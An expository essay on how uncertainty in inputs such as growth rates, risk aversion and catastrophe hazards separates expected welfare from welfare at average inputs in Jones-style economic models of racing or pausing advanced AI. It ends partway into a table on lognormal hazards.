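# Expected welfare versus welfare at average inputs in economic models of AI catastrophe

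## Two ways to compute welfare when the inputs are uncertain

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often treat it as a gamble. It could make the economy grow much faster than it ever has, or it could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. A model of this gamble takes inputs such as the growth rate with AI, the probability of catastrophe and the weight on future years. It uses them to calculate welfare under two policies, racing and pausing, and ranks the policies by the result. Racing means deploying the AI now, with faster growth and the risk of catastrophe. Under a pause, society delays or forgoes the AI, so growth stays ordinary and there is less AI risk or none.

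Nobody knows the inputs precisely, and a modeller can handle this in two ways. The first is to replace each uncertain input with a single central value, normally its mean, and compute welfare once, which gives plug-in welfare. The second is to compute welfare for every value the input might take and average the results, weighted by probability, which gives expected welfare. The two are equal when welfare is a straight-line function of the input and generally differ when the function curves. Expected welfare minus plug-in welfare at the mean is called the Jensen gap, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who published the underlying inequality in 1906.

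The plug-in method is popular because averaging over every case is often difficult. Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017), in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*, describe it as common in fields from statistical mechanics to machine learning, where researchers use it and then try to show that the error is small. Savage (2026), in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, blames the same error for projects that run late and over budget. There is less reason to expect a small error in models of AI catastrophe, because survival and utility both curve strongly over the range of disputed values.

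### Jones's model of the choice

The best-known economic treatment of the gamble is *The AI Dilemma* by Charles I. Jones of Stanford (Jones 2024). The equations and numbers used here come from an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). Jones presents two models. The first concerns how long to keep a risky AI running. The second is a yes-or-no choice, and is more useful for seeing the effect of uncertainty.

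In the second model a person's utility in a given year depends on consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

This is CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) utility, the standard form in macroeconomics. The parameter γ sets its curvature, meaning how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ = 1, a logarithm replaces the second term and utility rises without limit. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards a ceiling of ū. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so if ū were not positive, a γ above 1 would make every living person worse off than a dead one.

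Consumption per person starts at c0 and grows at rate g for ever. A planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, discounting at an effective rate r. That rate is the pure rate of impatience, minus the birth rate (more people later means more weight on later years), plus the ordinary death rate. For γ above 1 the sum has a closed form, here with the initial population set to one:

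U(g) = ū/r − c0^(1−γ)/((γ−1)(r+(γ−1)g))

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling from today on, and the second is the shortfall from that ceiling. Growth raises welfare only by reducing the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks at the rate (γ−1)g a year as people get richer, so (γ−1)g is added to r in the denominator.

Racing changes growth from g0 to g_ai but carries a one-time risk p, a single probability that everyone dies at the moment of deployment. Since death has zero utility, racing is better when (1−p)U(g_ai) exceeds U(g0). The risk at which the two policies tie is the cutoff:

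p* = 1 − U(g0)/U(g_ai)

Below p* the planner races, and above it the planner pauses. (Jones writes δ and δ* for p and p*.)

In his baseline, Jones assumes 2% annual growth without AI, roughly the US average over the past 150 years, and 10% with it. The effective discount rate is 2%, half from ordinary mortality and half from impatience net of births. US estimates put the value of a statistical life near $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption. Once γ is chosen, this ratio determines ū.

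With γ = 2 and c0 = 1, the six-to-one ratio requires ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7 and the ceiling term is 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so U(g0) = 325. With AI, it is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so U(g_ai) = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Permanently growing five times as fast therefore justifies an extinction risk of at most about one in twenty.

The cutoff is very sensitive to γ, as Jones's results show:

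| γ | Growth of 10% with AI | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column is the "singularity" case, in which AI delivers unlimited consumption immediately. With γ = 2 even that raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because all it can do is remove the remaining shortfall of 8.3. In this case Jones's cutoff reduces to a short formula:

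p* = 1/(1+(γ−1)v) × 1/(1+(γ−1)g0/r)

Here v is the value of a year of life, which is six in the baseline. With γ = 2, the two factors are 1/7 and 1/2. A higher v lowers the cutoff because there is more to lose. Faster ordinary growth also lowers it, because people who pause will become rich anyway. A lower r does the same, because the gains from ordinary growth come in the future and a more patient planner gives them more weight.

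In the last column, fewer ordinary deaths lower the discount rate in the world with AI from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the ceiling term itself from 350 to 467. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk, and the curvature of utility does not reduce their value. The illustrations below keep r at 2% under both policies to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of medicine.

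All of these are plug-in numbers, because Jones varies the inputs between cells but treats each one as a known constant within a cell. Growiec and Prettner (2025) do the same in *The Economics of p(doom)*. For several combinations of discount rate, growth and risk aversion, they calculate how far away extinction would have to be, if it were certain, for a planner to accept AI. At a discount rate of 3%, AI growth of 30% and γ = 1.5, the answer is about 196 years. Such a grid shows how much the answer depends on each input, but a planner who thinks several of the cells are possible has to average across them in some way to get a single answer.

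### Jensen's inequality

The simplest curved function in these models is the probability of survival. A hazard h is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that no catastrophe happens during the period is e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which models an AI laboratory under regulation, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. This makes H = 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe in March rules out one in June.

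Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard from AI is either 1% or 3% a year, with equal odds, and constant over time. Over 40 years, the cumulative hazard H is either 0.4 or 1.2, so the chance of survival, e^(−H), is either 67.0% or 30.1%. The average of these two chances is 48.6%, whereas survival at the average hazard is e^(−0.8), or 44.9%. Averaging the outcomes gives a higher number because the curve e^(−H) falls steeply at first and then flattens. The average of the two chances is the midpoint of a straight line joining two points on the curve, and that line lies above the curve.

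A function is convex if every chord lies above it in this way. Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any distribution. For a convex function f, the mean of f(X) is at least f at the mean of X, and for a concave function, which bends the other way, it is at most that. MacKay (2003) gives a physical version in *Jensen's inequality for convex functions*, a section of his textbook on information theory, where weights placed along a convex curve have their centre of gravity above the curve. The Jensen gap is therefore positive when welfare is convex in the uncertain input and negative when it is concave.

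The size of the gap follows from a short expansion. Near the mean μ, a smooth function is approximately

f(X) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(X−μ) + ½f″(μ)(X−μ)²

Take the average of both sides. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. What remains is

gap ≈ ½f″(μ) × variance of X

The gap therefore depends on the curvature of the function and the spread of the input. In the survival example, f″ at H = 0.8 is 0.449 and the variance of H is 0.16, so the formula gives a gap of 3.6 percentage points, which matches the true gap to one decimal place. Doubling the standard deviation of H would roughly quadruple the gap.

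The approximation is exact for quadratic functions, and Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, show how large its error can be for other functions. The true gap always lies between the variance times the smallest value of ½f″ over the possible range and the variance times the largest. They also derive tighter limits. In the survival example, these put the gap between 3.2 and 4.1 points for any distribution with the same range, mean and variance, which is good enough for most purposes. Their method does less well when the input has a long tail. In one of their examples, X is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and the function is e^(X/2). The true gap is 0.351, but the second-order formula gives only 0.206. Opinions about AI risk also have long tails, so the formula is safer as a guide to the sign and rough size of a gap than as a substitute for computing the average.

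### A one-time risk enters only through its mean

When welfare is linear in an input, expected welfare equals welfare at the input's average value, however uncertain the input is. In Jones's model, for example, the welfare of racing is (1−p)U(g_ai), which is linear in the one-time risk p.

Suppose γ = 2, and one planner is sure that p is 5% while a second thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The first computes expected welfare as 0.95 × 341.7 = 324.6. The second averages 341.7 and 307.5 and also gets 324.6. Both pause, because this is slightly less than 325. A third planner who puts 95% on no risk and 5% on certain extinction gets the same number. As long as racing means taking the whole risk at once, the spread of opinion about p doesn't affect expected welfare, so a planner needs only the mean of p to decide.

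This result holds only for a one-time risk whose probability p is independent of the growth that AI brings. It fails for a yearly hazard, because the probability of survival depends exponentially on the hazard.

### The gap depends on what gets averaged

The gap of plus 3.6 points in the two-hazard example comes from averaging the yearly hazard. Another modeller might describe the same beliefs by the average number of years until catastrophe, which is 100 for a hazard of 1% a year and 33.3 for 3%. The average of these two waits is 66.7 years, which corresponds to a yearly hazard of 1.5% and a 40-year survival chance of 54.9%. That is well above the true average survival chance, so the gap is now minus 6.3 points, although the beliefs are the same.

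| Quantity averaged | If the hazard is low | If the hazard is high | Mean | 40-year survival at the mean | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard | 1% | 3% | 2% | 44.9% | +3.6 points |
| Waiting time | 100 years | 33.3 years | 66.7 years | 54.9% | −6.3 points |
| 40-year survival | 67.0% | 30.1% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 0 |

The expected value is 48.6% in every row because it is computed directly from the two cases, so only the plug-in value changes. Survival probability is convex in the hazard and, of course, linear in itself. Over this range it is concave in the waiting time, because each further decade of expected wait adds less to the chance of lasting 40 years. A claim that uncertainty "raises" or "lowers" welfare is therefore meaningless unless it is clear which input's mean is held fixed. Economists use the term "mean-preserving spread" for a change that makes an input more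 uncertain without changing its mean. A mean-preserving spread in the hazard changes the mean waiting time, so it is not a mean-preserving spread in the waiting time.

This problem arises in practice because people state AI risk in several forms. Gan uses both a limit on the monthly hazard and a 75% probability of catastrophe over a period of rapid AI progress, and converts the second into a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose one expert puts the probability over that period at 50% and another puts it at 90%. Averaging their probabilities gives 70%, or a 30% chance of survival. Averaging their cumulative hazards (0.69 and 2.30) and converting back gives a 22.4% chance of survival. If the two experts deserve equal credence, 30% is the correct expected survival and 22.4% is a plug-in error. A modeller who averages hazards may never notice the error, because a mean hazard looks like any other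 input.

### From the gap to the verdict

A Jensen gap on its own does not favour racing or pausing. The planner compares two policies, and each may have its own gap:

expected advantage of racing = plug-in advantage + (gap on racing − gap on pausing)

Only the difference in the last bracket can change the decision. Suppose an unrelated danger, such as a natural pandemic, threatens the world before the choice about AI takes effect. Uncertainty about its hazard makes expected survival higher than plug-in survival, which raises expected welfare by the same factor under both policies, so the policy that was ahead stays ahead. Uncertainty about a hazard that exists only if the AI is running can change the ranking, because it raises expected welfare only under racing.

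The gap between expected welfare and welfare at average inputs that would reverse a decision depends on how close the options are at average inputs. In Jones's baseline with γ = 2 and a one-time risk of 5%, racing yields 0.4 units less welfare than not racing, out of 325, so a gap of half a unit in favor of racing would reverse the decision. At a risk of 1%, racing yields 13 units more, and only a large negative gap could reverse that. The whole benefit of growing at 10% instead of 2% is 16.7 units. A 3.6-point change in the chance of survival would be worth about 12.4 units if it came all at once at the start, and less if it were spread over 40 years, because the early years happen anyway. Survival gaps of the size found above are therefore of the same order as the whole benefit of AI growth for a planner with γ = 2. A planner close to log utility gains far more from growth, so the same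 gap matters proportionately less.

γ and the discount rate stay fixed within each calculation. For γ, the reason is partly technical. The cutoff p* is a ratio of two welfare levels, so the units of utility cancel, but they don't cancel in an average of welfare across different values of γ. Measuring consumption in dollars instead of multiples of today's level multiplies welfare by a factor that depends on γ, which changes how much each γ counts in the average. A planner unsure about γ would first have to decide how to compare the utility scales. The discount rate is partly an ethical choice about how much later lives matter, and averaging over it would mix disagreement about values with ignorance about the world. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also holds risk aversion and the discount factor constant, while giving extinction risk and several other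 inputs their own distributions.

The calculations also treat the uncertain inputs as independent, so that learning the growth rate would reveal nothing about the danger. This is convenient, and probably false. Jones himself writes that the world in which AI raises living standards most is the one that seems likeliest to carry existential risk, and in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he says of high growth and high risk: "Maybe those two things go together." If they do, even the one-time p stops being harmless. The expected welfare of racing becomes

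(1 − mean p) × mean U(g) − covariance of p and U(g)

and the last term counts against racing whenever fast growth and danger arrive together. As an illustration with γ = 2, let AI either leave growth at 2% and carry no risk, or raise growth to 10% and carry a 10% risk, with equal odds. Expected welfare from racing is 316.25. With the same odds on each input but no link between them it would be 316.67. The difference is small because bounded utility leaves so little between slow and fast growth. With γ = 1.01, where growth matters much more, the same link costs 4.7 units, about eleven times as much.

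## Uncertain growth under concave utility

Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, which he says is high enough to give AI the benefit of the doubt. However, the growth literature covered in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) ranges from bottlenecks that hold the economy back to explosive growth. A planner who thinks several of these futures are possible has to average U(g) over them. If p is independent of growth, the expected welfare of racing is (1 − p) times that average. The curvature of U in g determines whether the average is above or below U at mean growth.

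### How welfare bends as growth rises

Take a single future date, t years from now, and set today's consumption to one. Consumption at that date is e^(gt), which is convex in g because growth compounds. Utility at that date is

ū + e^((1−γ)gt)/(1−γ)

and its second derivative with respect to g is (1−γ)t²e^((1−γ)gt). The exponential and t² are both positive, so the sign depends only on 1−γ. When γ is above 1, utility is concave in the growth rate. When γ is below 1 it is convex. At γ = 1 the logarithm exactly undoes the compounding, leaving ū + gt, a straight line.

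This holds at every date, so it also holds for the discounted sum over all dates. Differentiating Jones's welfare formula gives

U′(g) = 1/(r+(γ−1)g)²

U″(g) = −2(γ−1)/(r+(γ−1)g)³

Both formulas are valid as long as r+(γ−1)g is positive. Faster growth always raises welfare, but the sign of the growth gap (the Jensen gap from uncertainty about g) depends on γ. Uncertainty about g lowers expected welfare when γ is above 1, has no effect when γ = 1 (log utility), and raises it when γ is below 1.

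How quickly welfare flattens as growth rises depends on r/(γ−1), the growth rate that halves a stagnant economy's shortfall from the utility ceiling. With γ = 2 and r = 2%, this rate is 2% a year, which is ordinary growth. The shortfall is 50 units under stagnation, 25 at 2% growth and 8.3 at 10% growth. Ordinary growth therefore achieves half of the welfare gain that growth can provide for this planner, and the curve is much flatter at the higher rates that economists discuss for AI. With γ = 1.01, the halfway rate is 200% a year, so U is almost straight over any ordinary range of growth rates.

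### Three forecasts with a mean of 10%

The following illustrations keep Jones's baseline and change only the forecast of growth with AI. Suppose growth with AI will be either 2% or 18% forever, with equal odds, so that the mean is 10%, as in Jones. In the bad case, AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and people have taken the extinction risk without getting faster growth.

With γ = 2, welfare is 325 in the slow case and 345 in the fast one, so expected welfare is 335. That is 6.7 below welfare at 10% growth, which is 341.7. Ordinary growth without AI also gives 325. Using expected welfare therefore lowers the benefit of AI, if nobody dies, from 16.7 units to 10, and the risk cutoff p* from 4.9% to 3.0%.

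The equal-odds case is fairly mild. Many people who think explosive growth is possible also think it unlikely, so their forecasts are skewed. For example, a 90% chance that growth stays at 2% and a 10% chance that it reaches 82% still give a mean of 10%. With γ = 2, welfare in the fast case is 348.8, very near the ceiling of 350, but expected welfare is only 327.4. The cutoff is 0.7%.

| γ | 10% for certain | 2% or 18%, equal odds | 2% (90% chance) or 82% (10% chance) |
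|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55.6% | 86.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Each entry is the cutoff, the highest one-time risk the planner would accept. For every γ above 1, the planner becomes more cautious as the forecast becomes more uncertain, and the skewed forecast lowers the cutoff by more than four-fifths. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), gives about 1.5 as the value of γ people show in practice. Even at this modest curvature, the skewed forecast lowers the cutoff from 10.3% to 1.8%. At γ = 0.9, the same uncertainty makes the planner accept more risk, and welfare in the last column is infinite, for reasons given below.

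For γ above 1, the shortfall is proportional to 1/(r+(γ−1)g), so the expected shortfall depends on the harmonic mean of r+(γ−1)g, which low values dominate. With γ = 2, this expression is 0.04 at 2% growth and 0.20 at 18% growth. Their harmonic mean is 0.067, and subtracting r = 0.02 leaves 4.7%. A planner with γ = 2 is therefore indifferent between an even chance of 2% or 18% growth and a certain 4.7%. The skewed forecast is worth the same as a certain 2.4%, only slightly above ordinary growth.

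Growth under a pause is uncertain too, and U is much more curved at low growth rates than at high ones. With γ = 2, if ordinary growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, rather than certain to be 2%, the welfare of pausing falls by 1.7 units. The same spread of one point either way around 10% would lower the welfare of racing by only 0.06. If AI growth were known to be 10%, uncertainty about ordinary growth would raise the cutoff from 4.9% to 5.4%. Modeling uncertainty about AI growth but fixing growth under a pause at 2% therefore makes the pause look slightly better than it should.

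### Why the second-order formula misses

The second-order formula estimates the gap as half the curvature of U at mean growth times the variance of growth. In the equal-odds case with γ = 2, U″ at 10% growth is −1,157 and the variance of g is 0.0064, so the estimate is −3.7. The true gap is −6.7, so the formula misses almost half of it.

The reason is visible in the algebra. Let m be r plus mean growth, here 0.12, and let d be the distance of each case from the mean, here 0.08. The average shortfall is

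½ × [1/(m−d) + 1/(m+d)] = (1/m) × (1 + d²/m² + d⁴/m⁴ + …)

The first term, 8.33, is the shortfall at the mean, and the second, 3.70, is the second-order estimate of the gap. The later terms, 1.65, 0.73, 0.33 and so on, add up to the 3.0 that the estimate leaves out. The terms shrink slowly because each is (d/m)², or four-ninths, of the one before. If the two growth rates were 8% and 12%, the ratio would be 1/36 and the second-order estimate would capture 97% of the gap. The estimate is accurate when the spread of growth rates is small compared with r plus mean growth, but forecasts of AI growth rarely meet that condition.

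In the skewed case the variance is nine times as large, so the formula estimates a gap of −33.3, while the true gap is −14.3. That estimate would put the welfare of racing at 308, less than the 325 from ordinary growth, although growth is not below the ordinary rate in either outcome. The fast outcome lies 72 points above the mean, which is six times m. The series doesn't converge that far from the mean, so adding terms wouldn't help.

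### What a small chance of explosive growth is worth

Replace the 82% in the skewed case with Jones's singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. The cutoff at γ = 2 moves from 0.73% to 0.76%. In general, if there is a chance q of a singularity and growth otherwise stays at 2%, expected welfare is 325 + 25q and the cutoff is

p* = 25q/(325 + 25q)

The cutoff is 7.1% when q = 1, as in Jones, 0.76% when q = 0.1, and 0.08% when q = 0.01. It falls almost in proportion to q because unlimited consumption is worth only 25 units more than ordinary growth. For someone who gives explosive growth a 10% probability, the verdict depends on that probability and on growth in the other 90% of cases, but not on whether explosive growth would be 80% or 800% a year.

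A lower discount rate further weakens the case for racing in Jones's calculations. If the effective discount rate is 0.55% instead of 2% and AI does not reduce mortality, the singularity cutoff is 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does.

Jones shows that if γ is instead at or below 1, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, meaning that any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. He finds this "unappealing" and adds that a large literature in economics works with γ above 1. The result is even harder to accept under uncertainty, because infinite welfare multiplied by any positive probability is infinite. A planner with log utility who assigned a singularity a one-in-a-million probability would therefore also accept any risk short of certain extinction.

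A finite version is nearly as strange. If AI has a 0.1% chance of raising growth to about 8,000% a year and otherwise leaves it at 2%, mean growth is again 10%. The planner with log utility accepts a 36% risk of extinction for this, while the planner with γ = 2 accepts less than 0.01%. The growth gap is exactly zero at log utility, so a modeller can safely use the mean, but the decision may depend entirely on an unlikely case that isn't visible in the mean.

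### Averaging growth rates and averaging consumption

All the gaps so far hold the mean growth rate fixed. An economist might instead average consumption, as a forecast of "expected income in 2066" does, which gives a very different result. After 40 years, growth of 2% multiplies consumption by 2.2 and growth of 18% multiplies it by 1,339. Averaging the growth rates to 10% and then compounding gives 55, the geometric mean of these two multiples. Their arithmetic mean is 671, which is twelve times as large and comes almost entirely from the fast case.

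Reaching a multiple of 671 in 40 years takes steady growth of 16.3% a year. At that rate, Jones's model gives a cutoff of 5.7% with γ = 2 and 50% with log utility. The correct cutoffs for these beliefs are 3.0% and 36%. No single growth rate reproduces average consumption at every date, because the fast case makes up more and more of the total. The steady rate that matches average consumption is 12.9% ten years ahead and 17.3% a hundred years ahead.

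If mean consumption is held fixed, the sign of the gap no longer changes at log utility. Utility is concave in consumption whenever γ is positive, so even a planner with γ = 0.5 loses from uncertainty. Log utility is neutral about uncertain growth only when uncertainty leaves the mean growth rate unchanged. A similar conflict appears in the literature on discounting. Freeman (2010), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, shows that uncertainty about interest rates raises a project's expected future value but lowers expected utility, because the planner wants to smooth consumption over time. A planner who ranks projects by expected future value can therefore reject ones that raise expected utility.

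Volatility is a separate matter. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, a study of how long people and animals should wait for a larger reward, consider resources that grow at a known average rate but fluctuate randomly along the way. With CRRA utility, the certain reward that is just as good grows at

g − γσ²/2

where σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations and g is the growth rate of average resources. If growth averaged 10% but fluctuated by eight points a year, a planner with γ = 2 would value it like a certain 9.4%. An unknown but permanent rate with the same eight-point spread was worth only 4.7%. Good and bad years partly cancel, so random fluctuations spread the logarithm of consumption in proportion to the square root of time. A permanent rate never averages out, and its effect on the logarithm grows in proportion to time itself. An economist who measures past volatility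 and uses it for the uncertainty about AI growth will understate the gap severely.

### When the average does not exist

The slowest growth under racing considered so far has been 2%, but welfare is much more sensitive to growth at lower rates. With γ = 2, welfare is 350 − 1/(0.02+g), which is 300 with no growth and 250 if consumption shrinks by 1% a year. As growth approaches −2%, welfare falls without limit. At that rate, the gap between utility and its upper bound grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the sum over future years diverges. In general, this happens when growth is −r/(γ−1), the negative of the halfway rate.

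The natural way to describe uncertain growth is a normal distribution, which has no lowest value. Suppose AI growth has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of eight points. It then has a 6.7% chance of being below −2%, so expected welfare is minus infinity. With a standard deviation of three points, the chance is about one in 32,000, but expected welfare is still minus infinity.

Looking at one date at a time shows where the infinity comes from. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of s, the expected discounted shortfall in year t is

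e^(−0.12t + s²t²/2)

The first part of the exponent grows with time and the second with time squared, so the second eventually outweighs the first. If s is eight points, the shortfall starts rising after 19 years and returns to its initial level after 37.5. If s is three points, it starts rising after 133 years and returns to its initial level after 267. In that case, a calculation that stops at 200 years would look normal. So would most simulations with 10,000 random growth rates, since probably none of the rates would be below −2%.

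The closed-form expression can also hide the problem. At −3% growth, it gives a welfare of 450, which is above the ceiling, while the true sum is minus infinity. The formula has changed sign, and the code gives no warning.

With γ below 1, the same problem arises at high growth rates. At γ = 0.5, welfare rises without limit as growth approaches 4% a year, so Jones's 10% already gives infinite welfare, and any forecast with some chance of 4% growth makes racing infinitely good. At 10% growth, the closed form gives 133, well below the 400 it gives for ordinary growth, which would reverse the decision. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 20%, which is why the 82% case in the table gives a cutoff of 100%. Only log utility gives a finite answer for normally distributed growth.

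Economists knew of a related problem before they modelled AI. Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) shows that the existence of expected CRRA utility is fragile and can fail when the distribution of outcomes or the prior information changes. *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) explains one of the examples. If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with known parameters, expected utility is finite. If it follows a Student's t-distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails, expected utility doesn't exist for any γ other than 1.

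Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails of this kind are hard to avoid. In his model, the change in log consumption between now and a date about two centuries away is normally distributed, but people have to estimate its standard deviation from a finite number of observations, starting from a prior that favours no particular scale. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student's t. The probability of a large fall in log consumption then declines as a power of the size of the fall, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with it. The product of the two grows without limit, so for any finite amount of data, people today should pay an infinite amount for one certain unit of future consumption.

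In the AI model, expected utility summed over time diverges even with the thin tails of a normal distribution. Geweke and Weitzman need fat tails for divergence because they consider a single future date, whereas Jones's planner adds up all future years, and a permanent growth rate has more effect the longer it lasts. Ñíguez and colleagues propose multiplying a normal density by a polynomial as a remedy. This keeps expected utility finite at any one date, although in their fit to US monthly consumption data from 1961 to 2011 it reproduces at best about a third of the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much fatter the tails are than a normal distribution's. But when the growth rate lasts forever, the term in time squared remains and the sum still diverges.

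### Truncating growth or putting a floor under consumption

The usual fix is to cut off the lower tail of the distribution. The table is based on the normal forecast, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, after removing everything below a minimum growth rate and rescaling the rest. The calculation uses γ = 2.

| Lowest growth rate allowed | Expected shortfall when racing | Risk cutoff |
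|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3 | 4.3% |
| −1% | 11.6 | 4.0% |
| −1.9% | 15.7 | 2.8% |
| −1.99% | 19.7 | 1.6% |
| −1.999% | 23.7 | 0.4% |

The mean of the truncated forecast stays between 11% and 12% throughout. Adding one more nine to the limit would push the expected shortfall above the 25 units of ordinary growth, and the planner would refuse the AI even if it carried no extinction risk. No evidence could distinguish a lowest rate of −1.9% from one of −1.999%, so a result that depends on the difference is worthless. A limit of 0% or −1% gives a stable answer, but the modeller has assumed away long declines.

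At γ = 2, the upper limit on growth matters much less than the lower one. Even infinite consumption adds so little utility that capping growth at 50% or 100% gives almost the same cutoff. For γ below 1, the upper limit determines the result and the lower limit barely matters.

Jones's p covers only the case in which everyone dies, so his model can represent a future in which AI goes badly and people survive in a poorer world only through the lower tail of g. Many people who worry about AI consider such futures possible, so the expectation that AI will speed up growth is not enough reason to ignore declines. The assumption that a decline would continue at the same rate for ever is more doubtful.

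Weitzman instead puts a floor under consumption, below which people die. He sets the utility of death to zero and derives the floor from the value of a statistical life. With γ = 2 and a life worth 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. He warns that the floor replaces an infinite number with a finite one that depends on a figure nobody knows. The multiple of 100 comes from estimates for a single human life, and he presumes that the figure for a whole civilisation is much higher. He thinks the only proper way to avoid this problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. He also concedes that for any fixed floor, enough data would bring the answer to its true value. The dispute is therefore about whether our ignorance about the floor outweighs our knowledge about the tail.

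Jones's model already implies a floor on utility, because he too sets the utility of death at zero. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which reaches zero when consumption falls to one-seventh of today's US average, or about $5,700 a year. If utility can't fall below that of death, a permanent decline of 2% a year yields welfare of 203 instead of minus infinity.

That floor is hard to defend as a description of people's lives, though. Jones writes that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so his function, taken literally, makes the lives of people there worse than death. The values of ū and γ come from American behaviour, and there is no reason to expect them to hold at such low incomes. A planner who considers severe poverty worse than an average life, but not infinitely bad, must choose a floor some other way. With a floor at 1% of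 today's consumption, the same decline has a welfare of 70, and with a floor at 0.1% it has a welfare of −45.

These differences have little effect on the cutoff when the bad case is unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of the permanent 2% decline. The cutoff is then 4.5% with the floor at one-seventh, 4.1% with it at 1% and 3.8% with it at 0.1%, compared with 4.9% without the bad case. Lowering the floor by a factor of more than 100 reduces the cutoff by less than one percentage point, while lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 doubles it. Weitzman's concern matters more when the bad case is more likely.

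A subsistence level makes the losses from falling consumption larger rather than limiting them. Tannira and Bettencourt discuss a utility function that depends on consumption above a subsistence level. As people approach that level, their risk aversion rises without limit. In Jones's model with γ = 2, this would make any permanent decline infinitely bad, however slow, because consumption would reach the subsistence level in a finite number of years.

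Ñíguez and colleagues mention that allowing only a finite number of possible states also keeps expected welfare finite. The forecasts of 2% or 18% and of 2% or 82% do this, and their averages exist because each growth rate on the list gives finite welfare. A list of scenarios also makes the decisive assumption easy to see. When γ is above 1, that assumption is the lowest growth rate on the list and its probability, and a reader can dispute a "1% chance of permanent decline" far more easily than the tail of a bell curve.

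## Uncertain catastrophe hazard and the weight of the upper tail

When growth is uncertain and γ is above 1, the cases with the slowest growth have the most influence on expected welfare. When the yearly hazard is uncertain, the cases with the highest hazard have the most influence on its mean, but much less on the chance of survival. Replacing an uncertain hazard with its mean therefore gives the worst cases too much weight, while replacing it with its median gives them almost none.

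### Why the mean is so far above the median

Opinions about the hazard from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the hazard follows a bell curve, suits such a wide range. The illustrations below use a median hazard of 0.1% a year and a standard deviation of 2 for the hazard's natural logarithm. The median implies a 2% chance of catastrophe over two decades, double the 1% that Jones calls a reasonable benchmark in his 2025 paper on safety spending.

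Moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the hazard by e², about 7.4. With a median of 0.1% a year, this gives a high case of 0.74% and a low case of 0.014%. Their average is 0.38%, almost four times the median. The average is higher because the high case is 0.64 percentage points above the median, while the low case can't be more than 0.1 points below it, since a hazard can't be negative.

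Over the whole distribution,

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With s = 2 the mean is 0.74% a year, and 84% of cases are safer than that. The share of the mean that comes from the worst cases is

Φ(s − z)

where z is how many standard deviations above the median those cases begin, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The worst tenth begins at z = 1.28, a hazard of 1.3% a year, and supplies Φ(0.72), or 76%, of the mean. The worst hundredth begins at 10.5% a year and supplies 37%. The safer half of all cases supplies about 2%.

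Disagreements about the mean hazard are therefore mostly about unlikely cases. Removing the highest 1% of hazards from this distribution and rescaling the rest would lower the mean from 0.74% to 0.47% but barely change the median. The mean depends heavily on judgments such as whether a hazard of 20% a year has a probability of 0.4% or 0.1%, and there is little evidence to inform them.

### Survival over 40 years

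The probability of surviving T years, e^(−hT), is convex in the hazard h because its second derivative, T²e^(−hT), is always positive. Expected survival is therefore higher than survival at the mean hazard. This was also true with the two hazards of 1% and 3%, but the gap is much larger with the lognormal above. There, the chance of catastrophe within 40 years is 3.9% at the median hazard, 26% at the mean hazard, and 13% when averaged over all possible hazards.

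The table keeps the median at 0.1% a year and varies the spread.

| Standard deviation of the log hazard | Mean hazard per year | 40-year risk at the median hazard | 40-year risk at the mean hazard | Expected 40-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
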